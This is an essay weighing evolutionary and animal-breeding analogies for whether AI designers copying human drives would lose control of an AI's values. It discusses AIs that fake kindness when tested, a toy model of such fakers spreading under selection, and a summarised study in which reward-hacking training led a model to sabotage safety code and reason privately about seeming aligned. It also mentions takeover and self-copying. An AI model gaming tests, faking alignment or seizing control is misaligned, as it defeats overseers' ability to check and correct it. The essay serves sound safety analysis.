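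Without diminishing returns, the AI would maximize Σ wᵢxᵢ and spend everything on music. If the copy had left out freedom, even the AI with diminishing returns would spend nothing on it. Turner's optimism therefore seems right for small errors in the strength of drives that have a natural limit, as hunger does. It seems wrong for a missing drive, or for one like Sympathy Reward if the AI's desire for more pleasure in the world never levels off.

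The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that safety may not require humanlike motives. He makes this argument in a 2025 essay, partly a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He accepts that if a superintelligent AI pursued slightly wrong goals as hard as it could, the result might be worthless to us. But he thinks we should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, instead of AIs we trust to run the future without correction. He expects errors in an AI's motives for refusing certain actions to matter less than errors in its goals for the whole future.

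Carlsmith compares this to recognizing cats. An image classifier can have a strange, inhuman concept of a cat and still label nearly every photograph correctly. The strangeness would matter much more if you asked it for the most catlike image possible. He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. If the AI uses this concept only to rule out lies, it may still rule out the lies that matter, just as you can often trust two people whose ideas of honesty differ slightly.

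Carlsmith calls a motive "humanlike" if it is built from human concepts, so an AI that wanted only paperclips would have a humanlike motive if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as we do. His argument is therefore not about copying drives, but it implies that a flawed copy of Approval Reward might be good enough if it is meant to make the AI refuse to deceive people, and that a perfect copy might not be safe. Carlsmith points out that the standard argument for AI takeover applies even to an AI with ideal human values, because such an AI could do more good by taking control. If it had many ways to do so, it might find one that broke none of its moral rules.

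Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training. Carlsmith considers this plausible but not inevitable, because developers might increase an AI's abilities only while it has no opportunity to do harm, and test it thoroughly before giving it one. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. He still thinks that relying on AIs with strange drives that nobody understands is extremely dangerous, and that developers should stop as soon as they can.

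Byrnes is less hopeful about AIs that help people with whatever they are doing. He expects such an AI to flatter people if it wants immediate approval, and to brainwash them if it wants approval in the long run. He would rather have an AI that tries to understand the dangers of superintelligence and tells people what their options are, even when they don't want to hear it. But he agrees that how good the copy needs to be depends on what the AI will do. An adviser's idea of a good future can be somewhat distorted, as long as people can reject its advice and it isn't so persuasive that they never do. An AI that acts alone could build whatever future it wanted, so its idea of goodness would have to be much more accurate. Byrnes calls the adviser his favourite plan, though he also says he hates it and expects it to fail.

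## Whether human designers would repeat evolution's failure

Selection in effect missed its target, and whether designers who edit human drives should expect to miss theirs depends on how similar their position is to selection's.

### Six differences between selection and an engineer

| | Natural selection | An engineer choosing an AI's drives | Who is better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | None | Can imagine new circumstances and test for them | Engineer |
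| Knowledge of the target | No concept of a target, but nobody can fake having descendants | A rough idea of the target, but only imperfect tests for it | Neither, clearly |
| Inspecting the learner | Depends only on who survives and reproduces | Can read every number in the network, but often not what it means | Engineer, somewhat |
| Correcting the learner during its life | Impossible | Can pause it, change its rewards or restore an earlier version | Engineer, unless the AI resists |
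| Number of trials | Billions of lives, in which most failures harmed few others | Many small trials, but few or none at full power | Selection |
| Speed at which conditions change | Slow for most of human prehistory | Fast, and the AI may make it faster | Selection |

Human designers' clearest advantage over evolution is foresight. Natural selection couldn't test early humans with contraceptives that wouldn't be invented for another 100,000 years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, compares evolution to someone who trains an AI without trying to stop it from failing badly in new situations. He says that even with simple methods, developers would create training situations in which the goal they want and its likely substitutes call for different actions, and others in which the AI seems to be unobserved. A designer who feared that an AI valued smiles more than health could put it in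 a simulated hospital with a drug that makes dying patients smile, but only if the designer had thought of such a drug.

Human designers understand their target, which natural selection could not, but they measure it less accurately. Selection depended on the genes people actually passed on, so merely seeming to have four children did not add to a woman's fitness. An AI that merely seems kind, however, can pass a designer's test of kindness.

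Engineers also have better tools for changing a learner. Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's connections at once, whereas natural selection could only keep the variants that happened to do well. Pope stresses that engineers can use this control without understanding how the network works inside. But gradient descent makes a network better at whatever the engineer scores, so it doesn't protect against a badly chosen score.

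Selection has the advantage in the last two rows of the table. An early human with a disastrous new drive usually harmed only a few other people, and the species carried on. Engineers can run thousands of small trials, but an AI may behave differently when it is powerful enough to take over, and the engineers might not survive a mistake at that stage.

Engineers work faster than natural selection. One participant in the debate estimates that selection needed about 50 years to respond to how many grandchildren a person had, while a big training run takes about five months, which makes engineers 120 times faster. But an AI that thought 120 times as fast as a person would cancel this advantage, since it could do as much thinking between one version and the next as a person does in 50 years. The same participant suspects that AIs may already do more thinking than that between versions.

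### Two levels of learning

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) makes the most detailed case against the comparison. Pope describes human evolution as two learning processes, one inside the other. A brain learns during its lifetime in the inner process, while selection slightly changes innate rewards between generations in the outer one.

The two processes ran at very different speeds. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two updates per second. Over a 20-year generation, this comes to

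2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

and then selection makes a single small change. Nothing in the outer process could correct a child's learning in the meantime.

On this account, evolution corresponds to the whole field of AI research, in which people try one design, see how the resulting AI turns out and then try another. A single training run corresponds to a childhood. Unlike natural selection, a developer training an AI can choose what it learns from and which actions to reward, and can change both while it is still learning.

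Pope also rejects the idea that humans were "trained" on the savannah and then "deployed" in the modern world. A woman who uses contraception today didn't learn her values among hunter-gatherers. She and her distant ancestors are separate training runs of a similar system. They had different experiences, so it isn't surprising that they behave differently. The human record therefore doesn't show what happens when one trained agent moves to new surroundings.

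He lists three things that a developer would have to do to repeat what happened in human evolution:

1. Deliberately build an inner learner whose own training objective doesn't mention what the developer wants.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process gets.
3. Let it learn without any supervision, limits or intervention.

Pope thinks no sane developer would do this, if only because it wastes so much computing power. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because its insane owners use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have almost nothing to learn from these explosions.

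Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard is too strict. He argues that if we had to ignore every past case whose mechanism we understood and which didn't apply directly to AI, we would have to throw out most arguments from past cases, which nobody proposes to do in general. He also asks us to suppose that the company with the landmines had built the world's most functional cars and dominated the market. Pope replies, in the discussion of Mowshowitz's response, that he chose the clowns to show that two situations can look alike and have completely different causes.

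Pope is right that we should look at causes, and the causes he identifies do make evolution a poor model of how companies train language models. But copying human drives would bring some of those causes back. For example, Pope explains the difference between modern people and their ancestors as the result of separate training runs with roughly the same rewards but very different experiences. Someone who copies R and then raises an AI in a data centre is also starting a new run of this kind. So the comparison with evolution is still relevant to copying human drives, though it illustrates the effect of changing E.

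The three conditions also fit a copier better than they fit an ordinary developer. In Byrnes's proposal, the AI learns continually from a reward function that its designers wrote beforehand. If it makes 1,000 updates per second and the designers revise the reward function every two weeks, it makes about 1.2 billion updates between revisions, roughly as many as the human brain in Pope's comparison makes between generations. The copier avoids the first condition to the extent that human social drives respond to other people's feelings, because such drives are close to what the designers want. Avoiding the third depends on how closely the designers watch the AI. If they could check and correct it every hour, it would make only 3.6 million updates between checks.

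### Ev and the modern humans

Byrnes replies to critics of the comparison in his January 2025 review of the debate about the "sharp left turn". He replaces natural selection with an imagined overseer called Ev, who watches over early humans and is later surprised by modern ones.

The most obvious fault in the original comparison is that selection, unlike a human designer, can't think. The story addresses this by replacing selection with Ev, who can. Suppose Ev wants people to have large families. Ev looks at a camp 50,000 years ago and sees adults who enjoy sex, love their children and have as many as they can feed. Everything seems to be going well. When Ev looks again today, the same sort of people use contraception and have two children. Their innate rewards haven't changed, but people kept learning and teaching each other, which created options that didn't exist when Ev first checked.

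Ev mistakenly took good behaviour in one set of circumstances as evidence of good behaviour in all later ones. An engineer could make the same mistake with an AI that keeps learning after its last inspection. The story is a better warning than evolution itself because the failure it describes doesn't require a blind overseer.

How much this should worry us seems to depend largely on what we assume about supervision, including how often Ev looks. If Ev had returned every ten years from 1800, the fall in birth rates would have been visible long before most of the world was below replacement, and Ev could have tried to do something about it. Pope would say that real developers can watch much more closely. But if an AI went through the equivalent of those two centuries in a fortnight, even a developer who checked it every day might miss the important part.

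The answer also depends on what Ev wanted. If Ev had liked early humans for their affection and curiosity and hoped these would last, Ev would be pleased to find that people today still adore their children, make music, and look after sick friends. Ev might also be alarmed by factory farms and nuclear weapons, which few people would have predicted from watching a small band share its meat. Someone copying the source of human values is closest to this second version of Ev, with reasons to be both pleased and afraid.

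### Breeding for friendliness

In a 2022 response to *AGI ruin*, Christiano argued that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because people deliberately shape how an AI turns out. He thinks people breeding humans to be friendly and *corrigible* (willing to accept correction) would quite likely succeed across the whole range of current human behaviour.

In an earlier exchange, Christiano had explained why breeding for a trait like docility might be easier than making humans maximize genetic fitness, which natural selection failed to do. A docile animal doesn't need a precise understanding of a complicated goal. He thought there was a reasonable chance that people could already breed a race of docile superhumans with basic methods. A defender of Yudkowsky's position replied that both sides already agree some kind of engineering that evolution neglected would produce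 a safe AI. They disagree about what kind and how much is necessary.

One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book complained that it devotes a chapter to natural selection without answering Christiano. The critic added that gradient descent has an advantage even over breeding, since developers can show a network billions of examples of what they want. Networks trained on examples easily learn to speak perfect English, which nobody could breed a dog to do.

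A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues in a personal answer that developers will shape only the traits of an AI that they check, and that its other traits may turn out very strange. The staff member compares this to the colour of tigers. Tigers look bright orange to humans, but their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection for hiding from prey never worked against the colour. Dog breeders have an easier task because they start from a known animal and change it a little at a time. Even so, breeding pugs and bulldogs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

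Another reader noticed that the tiger example can also support the opposite conclusion. Selection for camouflage worked, and the orange did the tiger no harm. By analogy, developers would get what they selected for, along with some oddities that don't matter. The MIRI staff member's answer holds only if something developers didn't check will matter a great deal. The pugs illustrate this better, because breathing matters to a dog whether or not its breeder thought about it.

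The critic and the staff member also disagreed about how predictable training is. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the book that an AI's preferences might be so chaotic that two attempts would give different results. The critic pointed to experiments in which separately trained networks developed similar internal representations, and to theoretical reasons for thinking that networks favour simple solutions. If training is predictable, the danger is more that developers don't know which examples would produce what they want than that training could produce almost anything. Predictability would also help anyone trying to copy the source of human values, who needs the process to give similar results each time. But nobody has run such experiments on the process that turns innate rewards into values.

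A 2026 restatement looks at how dogs have turned out. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond strongly to human faces. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. But the essay warns that a superintelligent dog might not be safe. It could decide to get rid of its imperfect owners and fill the world with perfect ones, who loved dogs and played with them all day.

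The essay adds that breeders and AI developers can choose what to reward, but a parent can't change what a child's brain finds rewarding. Developers could refuse to reward cruelty, for example, much as Byrnes would leave out spite.

The breeding comparison suits edited copies of human drives better than it suits most AI training, because Christiano's imaginary breeders start with people and strengthen the friendly drives they already have. The MIRI staff member's point about starting from a known animal therefore partly supports copying human drives. It would support copying fully only if the rest of the AI were human too, since an octopus given a dog's drives would no longer be a known animal.

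### Domesticated and safe

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use domestication to answer a different evolutionary argument. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition between companies will subject AIs to natural selection and so make them selfish. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin thought sufficient for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents.

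Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that spaniels meet them too. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and have killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Selfishness tends to result when selection is *blind*, meaning no intelligent agent chooses which individuals reproduce. AIs are still domesticated, in that people decide which models to develop, copy and release.

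The same applies to markets, in their view. Airlines have competed fiercely for decades, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines that crash. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many uses and its workings are poorly understood. But they note that breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing what genes were, though some of their crops turned out poisonous.

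This is a convincing reply to the claim that competition *must* produce selfish AIs. It is less reassuring about safety in general, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. An army could breed AIs to kill, and these would count as domesticated because people controlled their reproduction. An AI could also "go feral" by copying itself without permission. If such AIs varied and competed for computing power, blind selection would begin, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger.

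Blind selection produced human drives, including the desire to stay alive and get one's own way. An AI with a faithful copy of those drives would inherit some of what blind selection produced, even if people had controlled every step of its development. Boudry and Friederich don't discuss this complication when they say they expect AIs not to become selfish by default because blind selection didn't make them. Designers who copied human drives would have to breed or edit the selfishness out, as the first people to keep wolves bred it out of their animals.

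### When the animal is cleverer than the breeder

No breeder has worked with an animal cleverer than themselves, so we can't tell from dogs and cattle whether breeding for friendliness would work on a superintelligent AI. A wolf that growls at people doesn't know that growling will keep it from having puppies, but a clever enough AI might understand what its developers were selecting for and behave accordingly until it no longer needed to.

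A small model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 1 percent of a population of AIs are fakers, which don't care about people but know when someone is testing them. In each generation, the developers test every AI for kindness and copy those that pass. Half of the other AIs pass, because honest agents sometimes make mistakes. A faker passes unless the developers catch it, which happens with probability *c*. Each round of selection therefore multiplies the ratio of fakers to others by

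(1 − c) / 0.5

If the developers never catch a faker, the ratio of fakers to other AIs doubles every generation. Fakers make up about 24 percent of the AIs after five generations and about 91 percent after ten. If the developers catch 60 percent of fakers, the ratio falls by a fifth each generation and the fakers slowly disappear. At 50 percent, the ratio stays constant. The numbers are invented, but they show that the same breeding programme can produce friendly AIs or treacherous ones, depending on how well the developers detect faking. An AI that becomes cleverer lowers *c*, the share of fakers caught.

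Boudry and Friederich have two replies to the worry that AIs might hide their selfishness. First, an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the argument seems to assume its conclusion. Second, they know of no good reason to expect the deception to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and selecting against it, which would have to happen for natural selection to be responsible.

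The first reply is fair if the AIs start without selfish drives. It doesn't help a developer who copies human drives into an AI, since that AI could behave well for selfish reasons, as plenty of people do at job interviews. The second reply answers Hendrycks, who blames natural selection, but a developer would have just as much to fear from a single deceptive AI that appeared in one generation. Boudry and Friederich agree, and set such cases aside because they aren't Darwinian.

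Christiano replies that the breeders could become smarter along with the people they bred, if the smartest of the currently friendly humans ran the programme at each stage. He expects such a programme to break down eventually, but only at a level far beyond current human abilities. AI developers could similarly use one trusted model to help supervise the next, slightly more capable one. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume a huge gap in intelligence between the AI and its overseers, and that this gap is avoidable.

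This would keep *c* high as long as each generation of overseers was trustworthy. But an error could spread, because a faker that got through would help judge the next generation. How well this works depends largely on how small the steps are and whether people have time to check the overseers between them. Dog breeders had thousands of years, while a company racing its competitors may be tempted to skip a step.

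### Evidence from AI training

Experiments on AI systems can test some of these claims about engineers more directly than evidence from dogs or foragers can. Two recent experiments support different conclusions about how well developers can control what an AI learns. Neither tested copied human drives, so they don't show what human rewards would produce in an AI.

In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. One trick was to make a program exit early with a "success" code, so that the grader recorded a pass even though the program didn't work. The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that they knew allowed such cheating.

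The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to seem aligned while having other goals. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it worked more independently.

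This supports the critics in two ways. Rewarding one kind of bad behaviour changed how the model acted far outside the situations where it had earned the rewards, and the first attempt to correct the behaviour worked mainly where the researchers were most likely to look. The result resembles the faker in the model above, though it arose in a single training run rather than over generations. The 12 percent doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice, because the researchers had taught the model the tricks and picked tasks where they worked.

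But the same study also shows that engineers can do what selection couldn't. The researchers noticed the problem, guessed at its cause and tried several remedies. In one, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent, probably because cheating no longer taught the model to think of itself as an AI that breaks rules. This matters for copying the source of human values, because it shows that the same reward can lead to different values depending on what the learner takes its own action to mean. People are similar, since a boy can bluff at cards without becoming a liar.

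The second result favours the engineers more clearly. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers, AI systems that do research themselves, mitigated all ten of their target failures. If this holds up, developers may be able to correct AIs much faster than human researchers could alone, which would reduce one of selection's two advantages in the table. It would also be a step towards Christiano's programme, in which AIs help supervise other AIs.

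Ten successes out of ten are impressive, but the method could still fail often. Even if the ten were a random sample of all the ways an AI can go wrong, a method that worked only 74 percent of the time would succeed on all ten about once in twenty tries. They aren't a random sample, though, because a target has to be a failure that someone has already identified. Ev could easily have listed the faults of early humans, but the list wouldn't have included contraception.
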